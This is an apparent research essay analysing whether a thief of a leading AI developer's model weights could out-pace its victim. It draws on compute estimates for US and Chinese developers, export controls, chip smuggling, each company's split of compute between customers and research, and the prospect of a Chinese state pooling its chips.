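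The same range applies to a thief with more chips. It would need between 1.5 and 2.25 times its victim's research compute to move 50% faster than the victim. At that speed, it would make up 10 baseline months in four calendar months.

### If the model is expensive to run

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that stolen weights would be worth less if models became very expensive to run. Writing soon after the first reasoning models appeared, Ord imagines that training runs stay the size of GPT-4's while developers improve answers by using 100 times more inference on each task. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for all the inference. At the scale on which leading companies use their models, the inference would cost far more than the training.

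A thief who wants a research staff has no customers to serve, so the last step may not apply. Ord's appendix offers a way to check. To a first approximation, the compute for training is the model's size times the number of tokens it reads, and the compute for running it is its size times the number of tokens it writes. For a GPT-4-sized model, Ord assumes about 10 trillion training tokens. The thief therefore spends as much on running the model as the victim spent on training it once the thief's copies have written 10 trillion tokens. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second without a break, this takes:

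| Copies at work | Time until running costs match training costs |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about six years |
| 10,000 | about eight months |
| 300,000 | about eight days |

Stealing the weights would save a lot for a thief with a small research staff. But if the thief ran as many automated researchers as the American company in AI Futures Project's later scenario, the saving would soon be trivial compared with its running costs.

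But a research thief gains more than the saving, because it may not know how to train such a model at any price. The victim also has to pay to run its own copies, so expensive inference makes chips more important to both sides. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed 100 times more inference, those chips could run only tens of thousands. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run only thousands, and a state with very few chips might run too few copies to do much research.

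Ord also considers developers who use the extra inference during training, which would make stolen weights more valuable. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from Google DeepMind that searched for better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose those moves without searching. It repeated this over 4.9 million games against itself. The final network played at roughly the level of a human professional without search, and far beyond any human with it. Anyone who copied that network would have benefited from all those games without having to run them. Ord expects developers to use extra inference in both ways, so the argument that theft is losing its value applies to only part of what they do.

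### China's chips in late 2026

China has much less compute than the United States. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much. AI Futures Project's figures for 2024 implied that it had five times as much. The gap may have grown, or the two sources may count compute differently.

The difference is easier to see in individual data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much electricity its chips could use by counting the cooling units in satellite photographs and working out how much heat these could remove. They used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it had probably installed.

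Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre in China has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. The paper projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

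Cottier and Bye searched widely for other large Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three data centres of that size would together have about a fifth of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. China also has many smaller sites, and its total compute may well be larger than any one American developer's, but many companies share it (see "A state that pools its compute after a theft").

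### What could change by 2030

A country's share of the world's AI chips can change quickly because most of the chips are new. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the past year's sales make up about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold. A thief that got most of next year's chips could overtake a victim that has a much larger stock today.

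China is unlikely to make that many itself. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia this year. The article summarizes a longer report, also from Epoch AI, which projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the totals are equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

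Huawei's main problem for now is getting enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor very fast. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects these to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

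Epoch AI also considers scenarios that favour Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is many times what any AI developer had in 2025, but Nvidia should be making about seven times as much by 2028.

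These comparisons use the chips' rated performance, which probably overstates how well Huawei's chips do in practice, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. A thief that had to move a stolen model onto Huawei chips might have similar trouble, though the stolen model could help to fix it.

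If American export policy allowed it, a Chinese thief could get more computing power, and sooner, by buying American chips than by relying on Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

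According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China. For comparison, OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the smuggled chips were as efficient as OpenAI's, they would have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, well above that of Huawei's whole output for 2026.

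The article's public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this difference arises only because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The figures also include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, though it can't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which comes from SemiAnalysis's own data. The chips have presumably also gone to many different buyers.

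Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need an American licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips to China. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

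Rented chips would be less useful to a thief than to an honest customer. Running a stolen American model in a data centre full of American chips would risk discovery, and the data centre's owner could cut off access at any time. A Chinese thief could still rent chips abroad for its ordinary business and keep its chips at home for the stolen model, though the new rule makes this harder.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how all this might add up. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, the American government makes deals with China and lets its companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences to export H200s. The American advantage in 2030 would be:

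| American policy | If Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | If it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

China does not get ahead in any of these cases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others object that strict controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. The table shows that if strict controls caused fast growth in Chinese chipmaking and deals prevented it, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, so strict controls would have gained nothing by then. But Epoch AI's account of the memory shortage suggests that China is already trying hard and can't expand much faster for the next couple of years.

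The figures for 2027 may matter more, since Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher that year. Rhodium Group expects the American advantage in computing power to be about sevenfold by then with deals and 12-fold with strict controls.

### A rival company as the thief

An American technology company would not face export controls, and some have more chips than the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, for customers as well as research:

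| Developer | H100-equivalents, best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The differences are small compared with the gap between the United States and China. By the best estimates, Google DeepMind had a third more compute than Anthropic. As an illustration, suppose a thief had a third more compute than its victim and both used the same share of it for research. The thief's research would be 15% to 33% faster, depending on whether research speed grows with the square root of compute or in proportion to it. A thief 10 baseline months behind a victim moving at speed 5 would then need between six and 13 months to catch up. The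 ranges in the table overlap so much that the advantage could be several times larger or not exist.

Parent companies have far more computing power than their AI developers use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, roughly five million H100-equivalents. Meta owned about 2.3 million, more than OpenAI was renting. These companies use the rest of their chips to serve cloud customers or for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

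A company with Google's five million chips would have about four times Anthropic's compute. Even under the square-root rule, it would be twice as fast and could close a gap of 10 baseline months in about two calendar months. No Chinese thief has a comparable advantage. But the company would have to take the chips from the businesses that earn most of its money and from cloud customers who have contracts. Anthropic itself rents some of Google's chips.

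AI developers commonly rent chips from competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, although SpaceX's AI division competes with it. A thief that rented chips to its victim could take them back, increasing its own computing power while reducing the victim's. Suppose each used 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and 300,000 of the victim's belonged to the thief. If the thief took these back, it would have 1.5 million to the victim's 0.9 million, or two-thirds more. The thief would first have to break the contract or wait for it to end, and the victim could look for chips elsewhere.

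The number of companies that could have more computing power than a leading developer is probably falling. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total grew about threefold, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's may be growing even faster than OpenAI's. If the two companies together started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% of it within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as a simple illustration, and either company's growth could slow long before then. But if the trend continues for even two or three years, it will be much harder for a thief to have more chips than its victim.

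## Compute spent on customers and compute spent on research

A developer with many customers has to use some of its chips to run models for them, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. A thief with no customers could use nearly all its chips for research, so it might have more research compute than its victim even with far fewer chips.

What counts is the product of two numbers:

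research compute = total compute × share used for research

Suppose the victim has 20 units of compute and uses 40% of them for research, while the thief has 10 units and uses 90%. The thief is slightly ahead until the victim changes its share:

| | Total compute | Share for research | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Victim, before the change | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Victim, after the change | 20 | 80% | 16 |

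With 9 units of research compute against the victim's 8, the thief would be only 6% faster under the square-root rule. If the thief started 10 baseline months behind a victim moving at speed 5, it would need 33 months to catch up. The victim could match the thief's speed by raising the share of its compute spent on research from 40% to 45%. If the victim raised that share to 80%, the thief would move at three-quarters of the victim's speed.

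A thief with no customers can use all its compute for research, which helps it most when its victim uses little for research. If both have the same number of chips, the thief can have at most twice the research compute of a victim that uses half its compute for research, and at most 25% more than a victim that uses 80%.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

Neither company publishes a full breakdown, so most estimates start from their spending. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, though the research figure spreads the cost over several years. It estimates that research and training together cost about $5 billion that year, nearly three-quarters of a total compute bill of $6.8 billion. For 2025, it estimates that customers took a larger share, with OpenAI's compute split about evenly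 between research and inference.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running them for customers, so about 60% of the total went to research.

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 come from the prospectus it published in October before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller figure for all of the company's computing, so the $9.7 billion can't all be compute and probably includes salaries and other research costs. If the $2.4 billion was all compute and covered everything Anthropic ran for customers, about 73% of the $8.945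 billion went to research.

The last column of this table shows how many chips a thief would need, as a percentage of the victim's, to have the same research compute. It assumes that the thief uses 90% of its chips for research and that spending is a fair guide to compute:

| Developer and period | Share for research | Chips the thief would need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | 82% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | 56% |
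| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | 67% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about 73% | 81% |

All of these shares are higher than the 40% in the opening example. A thief with half its victim's chips, like DeepCent in *AI 2027*, would have had less research compute than either company had in any of these periods.

OpenAI's 2026 split between customers and research is harder to estimate. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference and took in $6 billion from August to December 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $10 billion. If inference still cost two-thirds of revenue, OpenAI spent about $6.7 billion on it that quarter. That is roughly half of the $12.5 billion it would spend on compute each quarter if it spread its planned $50 billion evenly over the year. But Anthropic's cost of serving customers fell from 60% of revenue in 2025 to about 15% in the first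 half of 2026. If OpenAI's cost fell even partly as far, well over half of its compute now goes to research.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that a successful product need not leave research short of chips. Kahn reports that first-half revenue rose 1,300% in a year while the cost of serving customers rose 135%. Anthropic gained a great many paying customers and still seems to have raised the share of its compute that it spends on research.

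### What might happen once AI does the research

A developer with a working automated researcher has more reason to keep its chips for itself. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, predicts how the leading company's use of compute would change:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
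| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running automated researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The first four rows count as research compute here, and their total rises from 65% to 83%. If the victim spent 83% of its compute on research and the thief spent 90%, the thief would need 92% as many chips to keep up, so having no customers would give the thief very little advantage by then.

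Compute for experiments grows the most because automated researchers have more ideas than the company can test. Running the researchers takes only 6% of the company's compute, but in late 2027 that is still about a million H100-equivalents, which run 600,000 copies. Dean doesn't expect the company to run more, since it would already have plenty of research labour and extra copies would take chips from experiments. A thief that stopped serving customers would presumably also give most of the freed chips to experiments.

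Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and some of it already looks wrong. It put customers' share of the leading company's compute at 30% in 2025, but they used about half of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Its figure for 2026 was 28%, very close to the 27% implied by Anthropic's accounts. The breakdown of compute within research is less reliable. The forecast has experiments using a tenth as much compute as training runs in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more on research and experiments that year than on its final training runs. Some of this difference may come from how each defines an experiment, and it doesn't affect the total for research.

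### How quickly a victim could move its chips

A victim can raise its research share without turning customers away, because its compute is growing fast. If a company that used half its chips for customers tripled its compute in a year and gave all the new chips to research, its research share would rise to 83%. Similarly, in Dean's forecast, the customers' share falls by more than half between 2024 and late 2027, but the compute serving them rises from 75,000 H100-equivalents to about two million.

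Demand may grow too fast for this to be painless. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes AI companies that spring, especially Anthropic, tightening usage limits and replacing flat fees with pay-per-use charges. Agents were the main cause, since a single request can keep one working for hours. Anthropic's service failed unusually often, and its attempts to save compute accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times. One of these faults took over a month to fix.

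Customers tolerate a good deal of rationing. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, while it was rationing access to its models. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes partly to customers finding Anthropic's models less impressive than rivals' at the time. A company that neglected its product for long enough would presumably lose customers to rivals.

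Competition for customers can also affect research directly. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably decided against a larger run, which would have taken more time and compute, because of market pressure. A thief without customers could have waited for the better model.

Some chips are also hard for a victim to move to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may not control the chips its partners use for this. Those chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Even if Anthropic had used all the rest for research, it would have spent only about 90% of its compute that way, the same share as the thief in the example.

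Contracts with customers seem to bind Anthropic less than one might expect. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who commit to spending a minimum amount over several years, but in June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. If it stopped serving customers outside these contracts, it would break comparatively few promises, though it would lose their revenue and much goodwill.

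Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers are far larger. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts its future commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts them at about $800 billion. Anthropic owes much of this regardless of how much compute its customers use, and it says in its prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay. Moving chips from customers to research would therefore reduce its income without reducing its bills much.

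It could still afford to do so for a while. Parekh reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its operating costs in the second quarter were about $10.6 billion, so it could have paid them for around three years with no revenue. Those costs are rising steeply, but even if they tripled, the money would last a year. A thief that is a little faster than its victim might need more than a year to catch up.

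A victim might not make such a drastic change. It might not know about the theft, and shareholders who had just bought into a fast-growing business would object if it stopped serving customers. A government might order it to stop (see "A state that pools its compute after a theft"). But a developer has reason to do more research even if it doesn't know about a thief. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this.

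### Customers pay for the next chips

Serving customers uses chips now, but the revenue helps a developer buy chips for next year. A thief that turned customers away would need another source of money to buy more chips.

OpenAI's customers cover less than half of its costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, according to leaked accounts, so customers covered 38% of the costs. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts the operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion. That implies costs also rose, to about $21 billion, of which customers covered a little under half. The two percentages may not be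 fully comparable, because the 2026 loss is an adjusted figure that probably leaves out some costs.

Investors paid for the rest. If OpenAI had moved all its chips to research that quarter, investors would have had to provide about $21 billion instead of $11 billion. They would also have had less reason to provide it, since they invest in the hope that customers will pay much more later. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so this is an awkward time for it to give up revenue.

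A developer could free a lot of chips without giving up all its revenue. OpenAI has around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, but in August these were on course to bring in only $1 billion a year, about a fiftieth of the annual revenue rate OpenAI reported in October. A company in a hurry could limit free use first and keep the customers who pay the most per chip they use.

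A developer with many customers can also use its revenue to rent chips from a rival with few customers. According to Second Thoughts, SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic because SpaceX's own AI models were not successful enough to use it. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. A company with a stolen automated researcher would have a better reason to keep its chips than SpaceX did, but it would forgo the rental income.

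How soon a lack of revenue would hurt a thief depends on how quickly the two sides add chips. Suppose the victim in the opening example quadruples its compute each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, and keeps its research share at 40%. The thief's small advantage in research compute would last about five months if its own compute tripled each year, and about two months if it doubled.

A thief that starts with more compute has more time to catch up. If it had the same 20 units as its victim and used 90% of them for research, it would begin with 18 units of research compute against the victim's 8. Even if the thief's compute only doubled each year, the victim would need 14 months to match its research compute. If the victim moved at speed 5 and led by 10 baseline months, the thief would catch up in about five months, well before its lack of revenue erased its advantage in research compute.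 The victim would have to raise its research share quickly to prevent this.

Some thieves could do without AI customers altogether. A state could pay for compute from taxes, and a company could pay from another business, as Google and Meta can from advertising. A Chinese thief in particular is limited less by revenue than by export controls and the memory shortage, which restrict how many good chips it can get at any price. Turning customers away would therefore reduce its future compute less than it would reduce an American developer's, because the American developer can still use its revenue to buy more chips.

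A developer's revenue is less closely tied to the compute it uses to serve customers than it might seem. Parekh notes that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Dean forecasts that the leading company will earn $140 billion in 2027 and spend $100 billion on compute, with customers using no more than a fifth of its chips. If a victim can earn that much from so few chips, it can use the rest for research now and still have money to buy more later.

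Customers can supply training data as well as money. Their requests show a developer where its model fails at real work, and the developer can train later models on some of those requests if customers allow it. A thief without customers would have to find or make other data. It could use the detailed records its automated researchers would leave of how they did AI research, the skill it most needs to improve. The leading company in Dean's forecast also generates much of its own data, and by late 2027 it uses more compute for that than for serving customers. The lack of customer data would probably hurt a thief less than the lack of customers' money.

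### Thieves with customers of their own

The companies most often suspected of wanting American models also need their chips for commercial work. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek sell AI services. MiniMax and Z.ai have sold shares to the public, and their investors expect revenue to grow. If one of these companies stole an automated researcher, it would have to divide its compute between customers and research, as its victim does.

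The thief's customers might be easier to give up. Second Thoughts says that Chinese developers have won little of the market, that many companies in China use American models, and that China doesn't have enough data centres to support use as heavy as America's. A company with few customers loses little by dropping them, but it also frees few chips for research, so it gains less than the opening example suggests.

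Dean's forecast gives a rough idea of how much compute China would have to move to research. Dean estimates in one passage that only 20% of the AI compute China used in late 2024 went to developing advanced general AI, and in another that 40% did. Much of the rest was presumably used for the big technology companies' ordinary business. Dean expects the share to reach 90% by the end of 2027. A thief that uses 90% of its chips for research has therefore already made a larger change than the victim would need to make to respond.

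The change would also be hard to hide. If a Chinese company with millions of users suddenly limited its service soon after a suspected theft, American developers and intelligence agencies would have a good clue to what it was doing with the chips. It could avoid this by cutting back gradually or serving customers with a smaller model, but it would free its chips more slowly.

American technology companies such as Meta and Google can't use all their chips for research because they also need them for their other businesses. According to Epoch AI, outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements in mid-2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta has since put much more emphasis on frontier AI, and it has fewer outside customers for its models than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could use its chips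 more like the thief in the example than any Chinese company could.

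## A state that pools its compute after a theft

A thief that devotes all its chips to research is still limited to its own. A government could pool them with other companies' chips for a single AI project. A country with much less compute than its rival could then run the largest project in the world, as long as the rival's chips stayed divided among competing companies.

### How much China would have to pool

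The share a poorer country must pool depends on how far behind it is and how concentrated its rival's compute is:

share to pool = (rival's compute ÷ own compute) × share held by the rival's largest developer

If the rival has seven times as much compute and its largest developer uses 10% of it, the poorer country has to pool 70% of its own compute to match that developer. If the developer uses more than a seventh of the rival's compute, the poorer country can't match it even by pooling everything.

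ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies could use around the end of 2025:

| Where the chips came from | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

The total could be between 1.8 and 4.8 million. Smuggling is especially hard to estimate, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000.

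China therefore had more compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic was using at the time. The Chinese government could not easily commandeer chips in Malaysia, but the 1.8 million inside China would have been enough to match either company. If it used 90% of the pooled chips for research, it would have needed to pool 44% of the chips inside China to match Anthropic's research compute, and 53% to match OpenAI's.

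A year later this looks much harder:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in China | 1.8 million | about 3 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | about 7 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | about 4.8 million |

The American projections assume fourfold growth during 2026, which Epoch AI inferred in May from forecasts of the two companies' electricity capacity. The Chinese projection extrapolates from official figures. A government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, put China's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS for June. One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second, or roughly a thousand H100s, so China went from about 1.6 million H100-equivalents to 2.2 million in six months. Growth at the same rate would take it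 to 3 million by the end of 2026.

If China pooled all of those chips and used 90% for research, the project would have 2.7 million H100-equivalents of research compute. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about 3.5 million, at the research shares estimated earlier (half for OpenAI in 2025, 73% for Anthropic in early 2026). Under the square-root rule, the Chinese project would move at 88% of its victim's speed, or 62% if it pooled only half of the chips, which is too slow to catch up in either case.

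The estimates are rough, so this could be wrong. If China has 1.7 times as many chips as the table shows, in line with the top of ChinaTalk's range, complete pooling would make the thief about 15% faster than its victim. If the victim moved at speed 5 and led by 10 baseline months, the thief would catch up after 13 months.

### Why a theft might prompt a government to pool

Without a theft, a government that wants to pool its country's compute has to choose which developer's model to run on it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have models of roughly similar quality, and each company could argue that its own should get the chips. A stolen automated researcher that was clearly better than all of these models would be the obvious choice.

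The government would also be in a strong position to set terms, because it would decide who got the model if its intelligence service carried out the theft. Giving copies to a dozen companies would make a leak much more likely, so it would be safer to keep the weights in a few places and bring the chips there. The government would have to hurry, because the model would lose its value within months as the victim built better ones.

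A cautious government might give the stolen model to one trusted company, to run on the chips it already has, rather than pool chips from the whole industry. The project would have far less compute, but this would be quicker and much less conspicuous. In *AI 2027*, China doesn't face this choice because it starts pooling well before the theft. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that China actually has a single national project that could take in a stolen model.

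### Mixed chips and weak software

China's chips come from many makers. ChinaTalk lists ten Chinese makers with usable figures, plus Nvidia and AMD. Code written to run fast on one maker's chips usually needs work before it runs well on another's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented.

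The mix of chips in China is less of a problem than it might seem, because Nvidia and Huawei account for almost nine-tenths of the country's compute, by ChinaTalk's figures. A project could ignore other makers' chips and lose little compute. A developer with good engineers can also handle more than one kind of chip, as Anthropic already does with chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

The larger difficulty is making so many weaker chips work together. Lennart Heim estimated in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate. Nvidia also wouldn't repair a cluster of smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it's unclear how well other engineers could repair one.

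Chinese companies have had some success with domestic chips since DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on them. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If that is true, the chips' software is good enough for a large training run, though perhaps not an efficient one.

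### Which work can be spread between sites

Splitting work between distant sites slows a single training run more than it slows other work. During training, thousands of chips process different pieces of data, then combine their corrections to the model before starting the next round. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the corrections come to about two terabytes. Sending them between cities at 400 gigabits a second would take 40 seconds. If each round needed ten seconds of calculation, the chips would be idle 80% of the time. Developers can use faster links or combine corrections less often, but combining them less often may produce a worse model.

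Automated researchers need to send each other very little data by comparison. Ten thousand copies each writing 50 tokens a second would produce about two megabytes of text a second, which a home internet connection could carry. Small experiments are also easy to spread across sites, because each one can run entirely at a single site.

Dean's forecast of how a leading developer will use its chips in late 2027 gives a rough idea of how much of the work this covers. Leaving out customers and monitoring, the shares are:

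| Task | Share of research compute | How well it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 42% | Well, if each fits at one site |
| Generating training data | 27% | Very well |
| Training runs | 24% | Badly |
| Running automated researchers | 7% | Very well |

About three-quarters of the work could therefore go to scattered data centres. Some of China's chips are also better suited to this work than their rated computing power suggests. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they calculate slowly. But H20s have a lot of fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk, an H20 may be better than an H100 at running a finished model.

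Pooling chips from several provinces would shorten a state's training run only if the state could split the run between sites. Epoch AI estimates that a run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Huawei's Horinger site. It also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and notes that more compute at one site helps developers train more capable models.

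A thief starts with a finished model and can train it further, so it can put the problem off for a while. When a model learns by trial and error, much of the compute is used to generate attempts, which can be done anywhere. A central site only has to update the weights. But to train a much larger successor from scratch, the thief would eventually need a very large site or very good links between sites.

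Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, repeats a claim that a network of that length works at 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. A network could achieve that by sending each job to whichever site had room, without splitting a training run across sites, so the figure doesn't show that the network can split one.

Distance matters less for the chips China rents abroad. ChinaTalk argues that network delays probably stop Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training. A reader replied that delays shouldn't prevent this, and that rules against sending Chinese users' data overseas were probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about delays for any training run that fits inside one foreign data centre, because its chips then need fast connections only to one another. A thief's main difficulty with these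 chips would be keeping a stolen model secret.

### Chips that already have a job

Most of the chips a government might pool are already being used by their owners. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which works from demand instead of supply, estimates that businesses account for the largest share of AI model use in China, at about 40% of the American level. Recommendation systems and surveillance also need chips, though the article describes the number as uncertain. A government that took too many could disrupt shopping, payments or its own police.

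The same article guesses that only about 20% of China's AI chips are working at any moment. Companies keep some spare for busy hours, and others may lack the software or customers to use what they bought. If the guess is roughly right, a project could get a lot of compute at night or from badly run data centres without switching off much, though it would get the worst-run chips first.

Chip owners would have good reason to resist. A company that gave up its chips would fall behind in its own business, and one that had bought smuggled chips might not want to admit how many it had. China's government could overcome open refusal more easily than most governments could, but stalling would be harder to detect, especially if the government didn't know how many chips each company owned.

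### The national computing network

China's government has been working on that last problem. In June, China Daily (2026) reported that a national monitoring system covered about 72% of the country's AI compute. An official said the government needs to know where chips are and how busy they are before it can schedule work on them. By September, the industry ministry had announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

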